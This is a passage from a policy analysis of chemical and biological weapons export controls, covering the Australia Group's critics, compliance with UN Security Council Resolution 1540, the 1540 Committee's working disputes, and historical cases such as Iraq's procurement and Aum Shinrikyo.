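Members of the Non-Aligned Movement resist a system in which some parties to a treaty decide what other parties may buy, but the movement does not oppose controls as such. At their 2003 summit in Kuala Lumpur, its leaders urged all states to take national measures to keep terrorists from acquiring these weapons and the materials and technologies for making them. In the 2004 debate, however, Iran said that peaceful use was an "inalienable right" and belonged in the operative part of the resolution. India said that the "flip side" of export controls was the denial of technology to countries with legitimate needs, including countries that had kept the rules.

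China argued at the same debate that non-proliferation rules should be fair and non-discriminatory, that all countries should take part in making them, and that developing countries must be able to share dual-use technology for peaceful purposes. It has since taken the argument to the UN General Assembly, where every state has one vote and none has a veto. In December 2021 the Assembly adopted China's proposed resolution on international cooperation on peaceful uses, 76/234. It urges states to promote such cooperation without prejudice to their non-proliferation duties, and not to maintain restrictions that conflict with their treaty obligations. It also asks the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The Assembly adopted a second resolution, 77/96, in 2022.

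The United States and many other members of the Australia Group voted against the 2021 General Assembly resolution, while most of its support came from developing countries. The resolution is not binding, and it does not specify which restrictions conflict with the treaties, which is the point in dispute. But China did gain a permanent place for the subject on the UN's agenda, and evidence that the Group's claim to set global standards lacks worldwide agreement.

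China criticizes supplier groups, but it joined the one for nuclear goods in 2004. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* (2024) welcomes the resolution, including its call for stronger export controls, and describes training courses that China has hosted for officials from Asia and the Pacific. China's complaint is about who makes the rules and whom they disadvantage. The complaint also serves China's commercial interests, because China buys a lot of advanced equipment and competes with the countries that sell it, but that doesn't make the complaint wrong.

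### Are refusals as rare as the Group says?

The Australia Group replies that its members refuse very few licences, so the controls deny honest buyers almost nothing. It went further in its 2025 anniversary statement, saying that its work provides the trust that legitimate trade and scientific cooperation need. This is plausible, since a company may well be more willing to sell a fermenter to an unfamiliar laboratory if its own government has checked the buyer first.

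However, the anniversary statement, like the Group's 2005 booklet, contains no figures. Some governments publish national licensing statistics, but the Group publishes no combined count of applications and refusals under its lists, so readers cannot check the claim.

Even a low refusal rate would not show that the controls are fair. Suppose members refused ten of 1,000 applications in a year, a rate of 1%. If all ten buyers were in the same two countries, scientists there would have good reason to complain. The rate also would not reflect sales for which suppliers never applied because the paperwork was not worth it, or licences that arrived after a laboratory's research grant had run out. Refusals by destination, waiting times and withdrawn applications would be a much better test.

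Critics have a similar problem, because a buyer may not know whether a sale failed because of a licence, a bank or a cautious company. Critics who complain in general terms of "undue restrictions" seldom identify the equipment or project that suffered. Confidentiality protects intelligence about suspicious buyers, but members could still publish totals. The Group should produce these figures, since it holds the data and makes the claim.

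### India's move from critic to member

In 2004 India told the Security Council that the Council should not prescribe norms on export controls, and criticised arrangements "among a select few countries". The same statement described India's own policy of controlling exports of sensitive goods and promised an effective and comprehensive system. India objected to having others write the rules. It could join the Australia Group in January 2018 without giving up much of what it had said, because as a member it accepts no binding obligation, takes part in every decision, and can block a change to the lists.

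India's decision to join suggests that at least some of the resistance to the Group comes from being excluded from it. It also shows that a large developing country with major chemical and pharmaceutical industries can find membership worthwhile, which counts against the view that the lists exist only to hold such countries back. But India had more to offer than most countries, as an important supplier with an existing control system, and the United States and others wanted closer ties with it. A country that mainly imports laboratory equipment cannot expect the same welcome, and the Group's criteria exclude it if it neither makes, exports nor trans-ships listed items. India's entry changes little for such a country, except that one of the Group's strongest critics now helps decide what goes on the lists.

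### The 2026 talks on the biological convention

The two sides now meet mainly in the working group on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention, which the parties set up at their 2022 review conference. Its mandate covers compliance, verification and cooperation under Article X. The parties work by consensus, so states that care most about verification need the agreement of those that care most about access to technology.

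A proposed mechanism with wide appeal would use a voluntary fund and match countries that need training or laboratory equipment with others willing to provide it. This would give poorer parties something useful under Article X. It would not limit anyone's right to refuse a licence, which is why members of the Australia Group can support it and why some of their critics consider it insufficient. Those critics want a binding agreement that covers every article of the convention and lets buyers challenge refusals. The United States rejected a draft protocol in 2001 partly because it feared the text would weaken export controls, and a new attempt would have to overcome the same objection.

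By June 2026 the parties had not agreed on verification or on a procedure for settling disputes over refused licences. A government that thinks a licence was wrongly refused can still do little more than complain to the government that refused it.

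## How far have states complied, and why do gaps remain?

By November 2025, 185 of the UN's 193 member states had reported to the 1540 Committee at least once on how they carry out Resolution 1540, according to the Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025). This rate is very high given that the Council requests these reports but does not require them. But a report can describe plans as well as existing measures, and a government can write one without hiring any licensing officers.

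The 1540 Committee's *Report of the Committee established pursuant to Security Council resolution 1540 (2004)* (2011) found that at least 140 states had legislation against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, up from 65 in 2006. Part of the rise may reflect better record-keeping, since the committee was collecting old laws while parliaments passed new ones. Even so, many governments outlawed the weapons within a few years, but they have been much slower to control materials and trade.

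### How the committee fills in a matrix

The committee tracks all this in its matrices. The Group of Experts prepares one for each state, mainly from the state's own reports but also from other official information, such as what the government has told international organisations. Each field covers one element of the resolution's requirements. According to the 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices*, a field can contain an X, a question mark, NA or nothing.

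The small island state with a busy free port might pass an export act that requires a licence to export listed goods but deals with transit only by letting the minister make regulations later. An expert would then enter an X for export licensing and a question mark for transit, which marks a measure that may be incomplete or not directly relevant. If the government had sent nothing about brokers, the expert would leave that field blank. The expert could enter NA, for "not applicable", only where the island had specified through a legally binding instrument that it does not possess the materials or facilities concerned.

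The committee marks an X when it finds evidence of a relevant measure, and a reference to a statute is enough. A state can therefore receive an X even if its licensing office has no staff. A law that has never led to a licence, a refusal or a prosecution can receive the same mark as one that customs officers apply every day. The committee warns that an X does not show that a state has met the obligation in full.

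Blanks, by contrast, can understate compliance, because they mean only that the committee has too little information. A country that has a good law but hasn't sent it to the committee looks the same as a country with no law. So does a country that has no laboratory handling dangerous pathogens but has never said so in a binding instrument.

Governments also help decide what the committee publishes about their compliance. The committee sends each updated matrix to the state for comment, and publishes it only once the two agree on the contents and the state consents. This is reasonable for a body that depends on cooperation, but it makes the matrix a negotiated summary of official claims that nobody checks on site.

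Some fields in the matrix are unclear even to specialists. *Complementarity of International Instruments in the Field of Biosecurity*, which compares three sets of international rules, lists eleven tasks that the matrix derives from the duty to account for and protect materials. Four concern accounting for items in production, use, storage and transport, and four more concern securing them at the same stages. The rest are physical protection, the reliability of staff and licensing. A search of the committee's website for the paper found no document that defined these tasks. The paper had to use a nuclear security glossary and the World Health Organization's laboratory guidance to distinguish "securing" a pathogen from "physically protecting" it. Health ministry officials with only a few hours to fill in the form are unlikely to find the terms any clearer.

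### What the 2022 review found

The committee's 2022 comprehensive review added up the measures on record for all states and compared them with the number possible.

| Duty | Measures on record, as a share of those possible |
|---|---|
| **Give no support to non-state actors** (paragraph 1) | 79% |
| **Prohibit weapons activity** (paragraph 2) | 77% |
| **Control borders and exports** (3(c) and (d)) | 51% |
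| **Account for and protect materials** (3(a) and (b)) | 40% |

The percentages are based on measures rather than countries, so the 51% for border and export controls does not mean that half the world's governments have them. One state may have an X for export licences and nothing for brokers or transit, while another has almost all of the controls.

Fewer states have met the more expensive duties. A parliament can ban the weapons by passing one law, and parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention already had to pass much of that law. Border and export controls need trained officers and a working licensing office. To secure materials, a state must first find out who holds them, which can mean asking every hospital, veterinary institute, university and chemical warehouse in the country.

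Compliance also differs between the three kinds of weapon, but by less. In *Remarks by Daniel Feakes* (2022), the head of the UN unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention cited figures from a background paper for the review: 61% of possible measures for nuclear weapons, 58% for chemical weapons and 50% for biological weapons. The figure for biological weapons is probably lowest because their convention has no organisation like the OPCW to help governments. Together, the two sets of figures suggest, but don't prove, that the security of biological materials is the weakest point.

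Progress since earlier reviews is hard to measure. The committee revised the matrix form in 2013 and again in 2017, partly to reduce the number of fields, so changes in the percentages between the 2016 and 2022 reviews may result from changes to the form as well as from new laws.

The 2022 figures are also becoming outdated. The committee has begun updating the matrices for its next review and has invited states to send new information by the end of May 2026, as UNODA reported. The percentages above do not reflect export control laws passed after 2022 or any later decline in enforcement.

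### Liberia, Costa Rica and the Gambia

Liberia last sent the 1540 Committee a national report in 2013. It is a member of the committee in 2026, as an elected member of the Security Council, and so helps oversee how all states carry out the resolution. In April 2026 its ministries and agencies held a four-day workshop in Monrovia on the Biological Weapons Convention, where a UN official discussed revising the 2013 report and updating the country's contact person for the resolution. UNODA left reporting templates and expected to give more help later.

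The committee knows little about what has changed in Liberia since the 2013 report, including whether the offices named in it still do the same work, but the report's age doesn't prove that Liberia lacks controls.

Costa Rica has got further and is writing a national action plan, a voluntary document that sets out what a state still has to do and in what order. The first workshop took place in August 2025. The second, funded by Germany, brought more than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and institutions to San José in April 2026. The range of participants shows how widely the work is spread in a country with a functioning administration. Someone has to decide which body will license a fermenter, which will inspect it at the port and which will prosecute a false declaration, and then find the money in each budget.

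The Gambia is at an earlier stage. In July 2026, its defence ministry and UNODA opened a two-day workshop to raise officials' awareness of the resolution and identify where the country needs help (The Point, *Gambia strengthens national security framework through UN Resolution 1540 implementations*, 2026).

### South-East Asia

By March 2026, six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had enacted national export control laws. Singapore passed its law in 2003, before Resolution 1540, Malaysia in 2010 and the Philippines in 2015. Singapore and the Philippines have since reviewed each other's export controls, and the 1540 Committee published the outcome in January 2025 (*What's New?*, 2025).

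The other five matter because South-East Asian economies trade so much with one another. Licensing officers in Singapore can ask where goods will end up, but they will get little help from a neighbour whose officials have no reason to keep records of such trade.

A missing statute in one country can also weaken a prosecutor's case in another that has met all of the resolution's requirements. Mutual legal assistance treaties commonly let a state refuse to help if the conduct would not be a crime under its own law. At a forum in Manila in March 2026, officials discussed using ASEAN's treaty to investigate export control offences that cross borders.

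Reports from the region can be thin. Laos's latest report on the resolution, the *Note verbale dated 3 June 2025* from its Permanent Mission to the United Nations (2025), is six pages long, according to the UN library's record. That leaves little room to explain how a government deals with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, their means of delivery, and its own borders, banks and laboratories, though length is a crude measure and Laos may have few relevant factories or laboratories to describe.

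ASEAN's leaders are preparing a declaration on "strategic trade management", the term many Asian governments prefer to "export control". The declaration could give the remaining five a political reason to act, although each would still have to pass its own law.

### Why governments put it off

Seema Gahlaut of the Stimson Center, a research organisation in Washington, concludes in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 Implementation* (2019) that most countries know what they have to do and why. Gahlaut trained or advised more than 2,000 officials from about 60 countries over 12 years. Compliance depends on whether leaders will put it ahead of other needs and whether anyone can show officials how to start. In some states, political will and guidance are not enough, because the state is fighting a civil war or has no legal framework for security measures of any kind.

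The low priority is understandable. A finance minister whose country has too few nurses will not readily pay for inspectors of a chemical industry it doesn't have. The benefit is also hard to see, since a successful control prevents an attack that would probably have happened in some other country. Gahlaut notes that UN outreach has relied on the two arguments that least persuade working ministries, that controls contribute to global security and that they give a country a reputation for responsibility. The officials she met wanted a case that would win them staff and money from their leaders, and an answer for companies that feared losing exports.

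Gahlaut puts part of the blame on vocabulary. In a country that hopes to grow rich through exports, "export controls" sounds like a plan to reduce exports, although most licensing exists to track and filter trade. She wanted the Council to adopt the term "strategic trade management" instead. Changing the name would cost nothing and might help in some ministries, but it would not fund laboratory inspectors. It is also unlikely to persuade critics who suspect that rich countries use licensing to hold back competitors.

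Rivalry inside governments also hinders compliance. Diplomats in New York deal with the committee, but customs, health, trade and police officials must carry out the work, and in many countries the two groups have no regular contact. Some agencies withhold information and refuse to share licensing decisions. Gahlaut reports a joke in which domestic officials call their foreign ministry's "Americas Division" "America's Division" because they see it as an agent of foreign interests.

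Gahlaut and others at the Stimson Center disagree about how much harm the resolution's vague wording does. The center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* says that many have questioned the words "appropriate" and "effective". Gahlaut thinks officials mostly raise such complaints when their leaders don't want to act, and says that some tacitly admit it. Her evidence comes from many conversations with people who came to her for training, who were probably more willing than most. She is probably right that objections to the resolution's legitimacy rarely stop a government that wants to act. But the eleven undefined tasks for securing materials are a real obstacle for someone who has to write a regulation.

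#### Reporting once and stopping

By 2022, 61 states, nearly a third of the UN's members, had submitted only one report under Resolution 1540. Most states must also write similar reports under several treaties and other Council resolutions, and in a small foreign ministry the same two or three people may have to write them all. States get no automatic reward for submitting a 1540 report and face no penalty for never updating it.

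The committee encourages governments to name a point of contact, and 157 had done so by March 2026. When the Stimson Center contacted these officials in 105 states in 2020, it received only 34 replies. Many of those who replied found reporting difficult and were unsure of their role. Those who did not reply are unlikely to be better informed.

### An assistance scheme with few customers

A state that cannot do the work alone can ask the committee for help. The committee has no budget for equipping border posts, so it passes the request to governments and organisations that have offered assistance. In November 2025 its website listed 46 such governments and 20 organisations. The committee had received five new requests that year.

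Madagascar, Benin and Guatemala were among those asking. The committee has also shared requests from Botswana, Colombia and Sierra Leone with the UN unit for the biological convention, which answered all of them, according to Feakes. All six countries are in Africa or Latin America, where UNODA has recently held several workshops.

More countries may need help than the five requests indicate. The committee publishes requests, so a government that asks for help also reveals a weakness. A government may also find it simpler to approach a donor directly, and much training takes place outside the committee's scheme. For example, in February 2026 India taught more than 20 officials from nine countries in Asia and Africa about the resolution and trade controls. The European Union also runs its own large programme.

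Direct arrangements also have faults. Gahlaut found that donors favour countries they consider dangerous or diplomatically important, which then get more help than they can absorb, while others get too little. Donors often attach spending instructions even to money they pay into the UN's fund for the resolution. Several donors may offer the same course to the same ministry, and some officials joke about colleagues who have become "professional attendees" at non-proliferation training. Donors need visible results on a schedule to justify the next grant, and can seem pushy to a ministry that is waiting for parliament to act.

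The committee revised its assistance scheme in November 2024 to pass on requests and process offers faster, and published a new request form two months later. It received five requests in 2025, so demand does not appear to have surged. The Stimson Center sees more promise in assistance that also serves a country's development. For example, a health ministry can use a register of which laboratories hold which pathogens during an ordinary outbreak, and is more likely to keep it up to date for that purpose than to satisfy the Security Council.

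UN bodies met in March 2026 to discuss sharing costs. UNODA said funding was becoming tighter and more competitive.

### A committee where one member can say no

The 1540 Committee can do little to push a reluctant state. It decides by consensus, cannot impose sanctions and visits countries only by invitation. In the year to November 2025, the committee and its experts visited four countries to help with their action plans. Altogether, 39 states have submitted such plans.

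The experts have even less freedom than the committee. They draft the matrices, so they know better than almost anyone where a country's laws are incomplete, but they have no agreed mandate to contact a government unless someone prompts them. They also may not tell a state which gap to close first, since every part of the resolution supposedly has equal weight. A government with a large vaccine industry and no nuclear material gets no official advice to begin with its laboratories, and it usually starts with whatever subject a donor offers a course on.

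The United States and Russia disagree about how closely the committee should oversee its experts. At present the experts' proposals go to all 15 committee members and proceed if nobody objects. The United States wants less oversight. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026) reports that in November 2025 it complained that the experts had been unable to attend regional meetings because one Council member objected. Russia wants the experts to work under the committee's strict direction and opposes what it regards as attempts to extend their activities beyond their mandate.

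Russia has a point about the mandate, because the experts exist to assist the committee and many states accepted the resolution in 2004 on the understanding that it would not bring inspectors. But a government seems to lose little when an expert explains the resolution at a regional meeting that its neighbours have chosen to hold. The committee still took part in 26 outreach events in 2025, but the restrictions let one government decide which regions hear from the experts, who know the matrices best.

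Disputes also slow work that nobody opposes in principle. In 2011 the Council asked the committee to consider preparing a voluntary technical guide to the resolution. The committee adopted its first one, on export controls, on 8 September 2025. Fifteen months after the Council renewed the mandate in 2022, Switzerland complained of "a clear lack of trust" in the committee and said members still had not chosen a subject for one of the tasks in the new resolution because a single permanent member had blocked consensus.

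#### No programme in 2025, no chair in 2026

The committee is supposed to adopt a programme of work each January. In 2025 it had no chair until 29 May, when the Council appointed Panama's ambassador, Eloy Alfaro de Alba. In August the 1540 Committee (2025) was still "working towards" a programme that would end the following January. It went through six revisions of a draft that year but never agreed on one.

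The appointment was late mainly because several of the Council's newly elected members wanted the same committee posts for 2025, according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a website on the Council's working methods. These members normally agree among themselves who will chair each committee, then negotiate with the permanent members. Resolution 1540 itself had little to do with the delay.

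The next year, by contrast, members approved the first draft of the programme for 2026 with minor changes. Britain, which has been vice-chair since 2011, prepared the draft. Laura Navalta, the British official responsible, told UNODA that the text deliberately avoided areas that could have led to disagreement. This gave the committee a plan on time, but it also means the plan cannot settle the argument over the experts.

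But this time the committee had no chair. Council members treat the list of committee chairs as a single package, so they cannot confirm one until they agree on all of them (Security Council Report, *July 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026). Agreement stalled over who should lead the committee on Iran sanctions (Massoud, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, 2026). On 19 August the ten elected members and the five due to join in 2027 jointly protested the delay, which *Joint Press Stakeout on Subsidiary Bodies by the Elected Members* (Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) calls the longest in the Council's history.

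In the meantime, the country holding the Council's monthly presidency served as acting chair, which meant the United States in March and Bahrain in April. An acting chair can sign letters and open a workshop, but can hardly broker a compromise between the United States and Russia in four weeks. The Group of Experts was also short-staffed. The Secretary-General had named one of the six remaining experts, Luiz Carlos de Faria of Brazil, as coordinator in January, but in March the committee was still considering whom to appoint to the three vacant posts.

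These troubles explain some of the committee's slowness, but only a small part of the gaps in national law. Liberia's report was already 12 years old when the 2025 programme failed, and the committee's chair could not have hired customs officers for the country. They do more harm to states that want to comply and are waiting for advice.

### The 2027 review and the proposals for reform

The committee has to complete its next comprehensive review by December 2027, following those of 2009, 2016 and 2022. It published a paper on how to conduct the review on 15 December 2025 and then started on the matrices. UN staff cuts have slowed translation, and vacant posts leave fewer experts to read the laws of 193 countries, which makes the deadline harder to meet. Britain intends to redo its matrix from scratch with several government departments, and other states with large industries could usefully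 do the same.

Only the Council can turn a review's recommendations into new instructions, as it did with Resolution 2325 in 2016. It will be under less pressure to do so in 2027, because the committee's mandate runs until 2032. The United Nations' *9204th Meeting (AM)* (2022) records that the Council also provided for another review before the next renewal. Members who dislike a proposal in 2027 can therefore delay a decision on it.

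The most ambitious idea is to rewrite the resolution to specify states' duties more precisely and define what counts as a violation. This would give the committee a firmer basis for judging compliance than an X. Gahlaut argues against it, and also against opening the resolution to debate in the General Assembly, because a new negotiation could undo years of work with governments that have come to accept the text. Her caution seems right for now, since the Council took more than eight months to agree on its list of chairs, and Russia and the United States would want opposite changes to the resolution.

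Giving the experts more freedom would not require changing states' obligations. The committee could, for example, treat every event in its adopted programme as already approved, so that the experts needed permission only for additions. But members might then argue over the programme instead, as they did in 2025. Letting the experts suggest priorities to individual governments would be even more useful, but some states would see it as the beginning of inspection. New Zealand's call for unsolicited offers of help met the same resistance in 2016.

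Other proposals avoid the argument by offering practical help. UNODA has drawn up a project to tailor training to the size and geography of small island states, which responds to an old complaint that countries as different as Nauru and France are treated alike. It has also proposed an AI tool to help officials recognise controlled goods. In June 2026 it was still looking for partners and money for both. Reviews between neighbours, like the one between Singapore and the Philippines, are cheaper, and officials may speak more openly to a colleague from a neighbouring country than to a UN committee. But these reviews are voluntary, and the governments with the most to hide will not take part.

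None of these would show the committee whether states apply the laws it has on file. Officials at a Japanese-Philippine forum in Manila in March 2026 repeatedly said that licensing procedures and control lists are no longer enough for judging a system, and that how early a government spots a risk matters just as much. The review could ask each state for yearly totals of licence applications, refusals, inspections of laboratories and stores, seizures and prosecutions. Small countries would object to another form, and a zero could mean either that there was no illegal trade or that nobody had looked. But if a state reported an export control law and no licence applications for five years running, the experts would at least know to ask why. Governments that already publish licensing statistics could send them now, without waiting for the committee to agree.

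## Do the controls stop chemical and biological weapons?

Even complete licensing figures would not show how many weapons the controls have prevented. Officials who refuse a licence for a fermenter seldom learn whether the buyer gave up, found another supplier or had only wanted it to make vaccines.

### Why success is hard to see

The best evidence that the controls work would come from buyers, showing that a weapons programme tried to get something, failed because of a licensing rule, and then gave up or lost time. Outsiders rarely see such evidence because governments keep refusals confidential, and a buyer who expects a refusal and never applies leaves no record. Failures of the controls are easier to find because they end up in court files and inspection reports, so the public record may well make the controls look less effective than they are.

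The Australia Group's own claims offer little evidence that the controls work. The 2005 booklet from Romania's National Agency for Export Controls says the common control lists have "significantly restricted" the opportunities of would-be proliferators. It also treats the growth in membership as evidence of success, though that growth shows only that governments want to belong. In the WTO's *Australia Group*, a chapter on trade rules, the Group's secretariat adds that licensing has raised proliferators' costs. The claims about restricted opportunities and higher costs are plausible, but neither text supports them with a case or a figure.

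Few non-state groups have tried to make these weapons. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 1999) found that terrorist organisations had shown relatively little interest in poisons and pathogens. Many of the incidents in a well-known survey were arguably attempted murders, suicides or extortion. Aum Shinrikyo was the only organisation known to have tried to acquire and use military agents on a large scale.

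Attempts are so rare that a period without attacks is weak evidence that the controls work. Suppose that, without controls, groups would carry out major chemical or biological attacks at random times, averaging one every 25 years. There would still be a 41% chance of no such attack in the 22 years since the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540.

### Iraq before and after 1985

Iraq comes closest to showing this trade from the buyer's side, because UN inspectors spent years reconstructing its purchases. *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005), by UNMOVIC, the last UN inspection commission for Iraq, counted more than 200 foreign suppliers of major items for the chemical, biological and missile programmes between the mid-1970s and 1990. About 95% of the precursor chemicals came from abroad. For most of the first decade, no international controls covered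 this trade. Only some of the suppliers knew what Iraq wanted the goods for.

The controls that began in 1984 and 1985 hindered Iraq's weapons programmes. Iraq acknowledged that measures by the Australia Group, the missile suppliers' group and individual states had significantly affected its programmes in the late 1980s. The chemical programme ran short of precursors and equipment, and the biological programme failed to buy fermenters for a planned production plant. UNMOVIC's later compendium, *Iraq's Procurement Activities*, attributes the chemical shortages largely to new export controls in the countries where Iraq preferred to buy.

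Iraq responded to export controls by using middlemen and buying from countries that did not yet have controls. It paid more but still obtained over 1,000 tonnes of precursors. The biological programme took most of its production equipment from Iraqi facilities that had imported it earlier for legitimate purposes, and it also used a vaccine plant that a foreign contractor had built. Licensing officers could have prevented this only before the sales, by suspecting that civilian purchases such as the vaccine plant might later be used for weapons.

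This is unusually good evidence, since the buyer itself named the controls as an obstacle. But the compendium's account relies on a 2002 declaration by Iraq, whose government then had a strong reason to describe its old programmes as hampered. Iraq also continued to use chemical weapons until 1988 despite the shortages. UNMOVIC (2006) reported that Iraq never overcame problems with the quality of some agents, yet considered that the weapons had achieved their main purpose in the war with Iran.

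Licensing also doesn't stop exports that the government approves. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, a 1994 US Senate report found that the United States had licensed dozens of companies to export materials that helped Iraq make chemical and biological weapons. Shipments continued even after the US government learned that Iraq had used chemical weapons. A network of Western suppliers also helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, although the Australia Group already existed. Brockmann notes that exposure of the network in the late 1980s led to much stronger controls.

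The effect of export controls on Iraq after 1991 is almost impossible to isolate. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, described bomb damage, UN sanctions and UN inspections all weakening Iraq's chemical industry at once. UNMOVIC (2006) was highly confident that Iraq did not divert dual-use imports while the UN was monitoring them. That monitoring worked alongside inspectors inside the country, whom neither Resolution 1540 nor the Australia Group provides.

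#### The conviction of Frans van Anraat

Between April 1984 and August 1988 the Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat bought more than 1,100 tonnes of a mustard gas precursor in the United States and Japan. He supplied it to Iraq through companies in several countries. The United States and Japan had both joined the Australia Group in its first year.

*Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (European Court of Human Rights, 2010) recounts the Dutch appeal court's finding that other suppliers of this chemical had stopped by 1984 at the latest, as international pressure grew. Pressure had therefore worked on nearly every supplier, and from 1985 Iraq depended completely on van Anraat. That should have left its supply very fragile, but the appeal court concluded that his 20 shipments let Iraq continue its gas attacks almost in full force.

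Prosecutors eventually used the Dutch War Crimes Act, not export control law. The courts acquitted him of complicity in genocide but convicted him of complicity in war crimes, for attacks on Iran and on Kurdish towns in Iraq. In 2007 the appeal court sentenced him to 17 years in prison, and in 2009 the Supreme Court dismissed his appeal. The appeal judges wanted the sentence to warn other traders that they could face long prison terms if they were not more careful.

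Such a warning may make some brokers more careful, but it came almost two decades after the attacks. Because the charges concerned war crimes, the judgment does not show whether an export official ever had a realistic chance to stop a shipment. Resolution 1540 now requires states to control brokering, trans-shipment and re-export, the kind of trade van Anraat conducted. A country with these controls could prosecute a similar dealer for the first unlicensed shipment, without having to prove what he knew about a massacre.

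### Aum Shinrikyo bought its chemicals at home

Japan was also a founding member of the Australia Group, but export licences apply only to goods leaving the country, so they did not cover what Aum Shinrikyo bought inside Japan. The National Academies' *International Case Studies* (2024) reports that the sect's purchases of chemicals and processing equipment attracted no official attention before its sarin attack in Matsumoto in June 1994. Japan had no law against manufacturing chemical warfare agents.

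Investigators did find that Aum had bought large quantities of sarin precursors. About four months after the Matsumoto attack, soil from outside the building where the sect made sarin also contained a breakdown product of the agent. Anonymous letters linking the sect to the attack reached journalists that autumn, according to the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan, and on 1 January 1995 the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported the sarin residue on its front page. The police still did not confront Aum. The National Academies suggest several likely reasons, including legal protection for religious groups, the lack of a law against making the agents, and the sect's habit of fighting every challenge. On 20 March 1995, sect members released sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people.

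Resolution 1540 would have required the missing law, as well as records and security for related materials. A clear offence might have given the police the grounds they lacked in the autumn of 1994. Record-keeping is less certain to have exposed the sect before Matsumoto, since a front company can also keep orderly records. The police had enough evidence to suspect Aum months before the Tokyo attack, so the failure was partly due to their reluctance to act, which new laws do not necessarily change.

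### Solvents for Syria and chloropicrin for Russia

Isopropanol is a common solvent and an ingredient of sarin, but it is not on the Australia Group's precursor list. The European Union restricted its export to Syria in July 2013. WorldECR's *Belgian companies prosecuted for unlicensed chemical exports to Syria* (2018) reports that prosecutors accused three Belgian companies of shipping isopropanol and other chemicals to Syria without a licence between May 2014 and December 2016.

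The companies said they had not known they needed licences, and alleged that customs officials knew about the exports, according to RNZ (2018). The court summons listed 96 tonnes of isopropanol, but reports gave the figure as 168 tonnes by the time an Antwerp court convicted the companies in February 2019. Duane Morris' *Belgium* (2019), a law firm's note on the verdict, lists fines totalling about €920,000, of which only €200,000 took immediate effect. One manager received a suspended sentence of four months and another a sentence of 12 months.

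The EU's rule allowed prosecutors to bring a case, but the shipments continued for two and a half years. The rule was sensibly designed, because requiring a licence for every export of such a common solvent would overwhelm officials with paperwork, while restricting one destination affects few honest sellers. But a shipping clerk can easily miss a rule that applies to only one country. The convictions do not establish that any of the isopropanol reached a weapons programme, and Syria could have bought the same solvent in many other places.

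Chloropicrin raises a similar problem because it has ordinary uses, such as treating soil before planting. In June 2026, the Australia Group called on the international community, not just its members, to adopt strict export controls. It also asked the OPCW to investigate the alleged use against Ukraine and identify those responsible.

Russia is a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the certificates the treaty requires for sales to non-parties do not apply to exports to Russia, and any licence requirement has to come from national law or sanctions. It is too early to judge whether the call has worked, and the Group gave no figures on exports to Russia. Even a complete halt to these exports might have little effect, because Russia has a large chemical industry. It would still keep members' companies from contributing to the attacks, which is a more modest aim than preventing them.

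### What studies of trade can measure

Economists can measure trade much more easily than prevention. *Multilateral Export Control Regimes and Aggregate Exports* (Fan, Handley and Limão, 2026) estimates how trade between two countries differed when both belonged to the same export control group. It uses a gravity model, which predicts trade from factors such as the size of the two economies and the distance between them. Using data from 1965 to 2010, it finds sizable increases in trade between fellow members relative to non-members, comparable to the effect of a preferential trade agreement.

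This fits the Group's claim that controls give companies the confidence to trade. But the study covers total exports, of which fermenters and precursors are a tiny part. The data that Fan and colleagues describe in their appendix cover the Australia Group along with the nuclear, missile and conventional arms groups, the Cold War embargo committee and NATO, and the effects differ between groups. Countries that join the same export control group are often becoming closer allies and trading partners anyway, so the effect of membership is difficult to isolate. More trade among members is also compatible with the critics' complaint that outsiders lose.

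*Sanctions and Third-party Compliance with US Foreign Policy Preferences* gives more direct evidence of what buyers of concern can get. Using bilateral trade data from after the Cold War, it finds that US sanctions are associated with lower dual-use exports from third countries to the target when those exports would undermine American policy. This suggests that suppliers respond to political pressure even when their own laws don't compel them. However, the sanctions may coincide with other events that make exporters wary, such as a war or a scandal, and the result concerns American sanctions, not the Australia Group's lists or laws passed under Resolution 1540.

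Neither study measures whether a weapons programme slowed down or closed. Dual-use exports could fall because a weapons programme lost its supplies, or because legitimate users such as hospitals and breweries lost theirs.

### Is skill the real barrier to biological weapons?

Some researchers believe that controls on goods and documents miss the main obstacle to biological weapons. They emphasise tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down, such as sensing that a culture is about to fail. In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Kathleen Vogel, a scholar of science and security policy, argued that American threat assessments treated biotechnology as materials and instructions that spread easily, and neglected the craft and teamwork behind a successful experiment. One of her cases was the synthesis of poliovirus, which researchers in New York announced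 in 2002. They published their method, but carrying it out depended on skills that the publication did not convey.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) extends the argument from individuals to organisations by comparing several state programmes, including the Soviet and Iraqi ones, with Aum Shinrikyo's. She found that money, equipment and written procedures did not guarantee results. When the Soviet Union moved work on an anthrax weapon to a new plant in Kazakhstan, the staff there still needed years to succeed, even though they had documents and experienced colleagues from the original site. Secrecy made such problems worse by keeping scientists from talking to one another and correcting one another's mistakes.

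Aum seems to support this view, since it produced sarin but failed with biological weapons. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of the sect, said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained person can follow a recipe for chemical weapons (Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011)). But the chemistry was harder than he made it sound. Aum had chemists with advanced degrees and a custom-built laboratory, and the National Academies consider its output remarkable for a group without state backing.

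A lack of skill may not always stop an attacker. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, which discusses the same study, points out that there are few cases to learn from, and a more competent group might succeed where one sect failed. The Soviet example shows that enough time and staff can overcome the skill barrier. Cruder attacks also require less skill. In 1984 the Rajneesh sect in Oregon made 751 people ill by contaminating restaurant food with a common food-poisoning bacterium, as Zanders recounts. Techniques get easier when companies sell them as kits or services, though Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answer that new techniques demand new skills. AI may weaken the barrier by helping people solve problems that used to require an experienced colleague.

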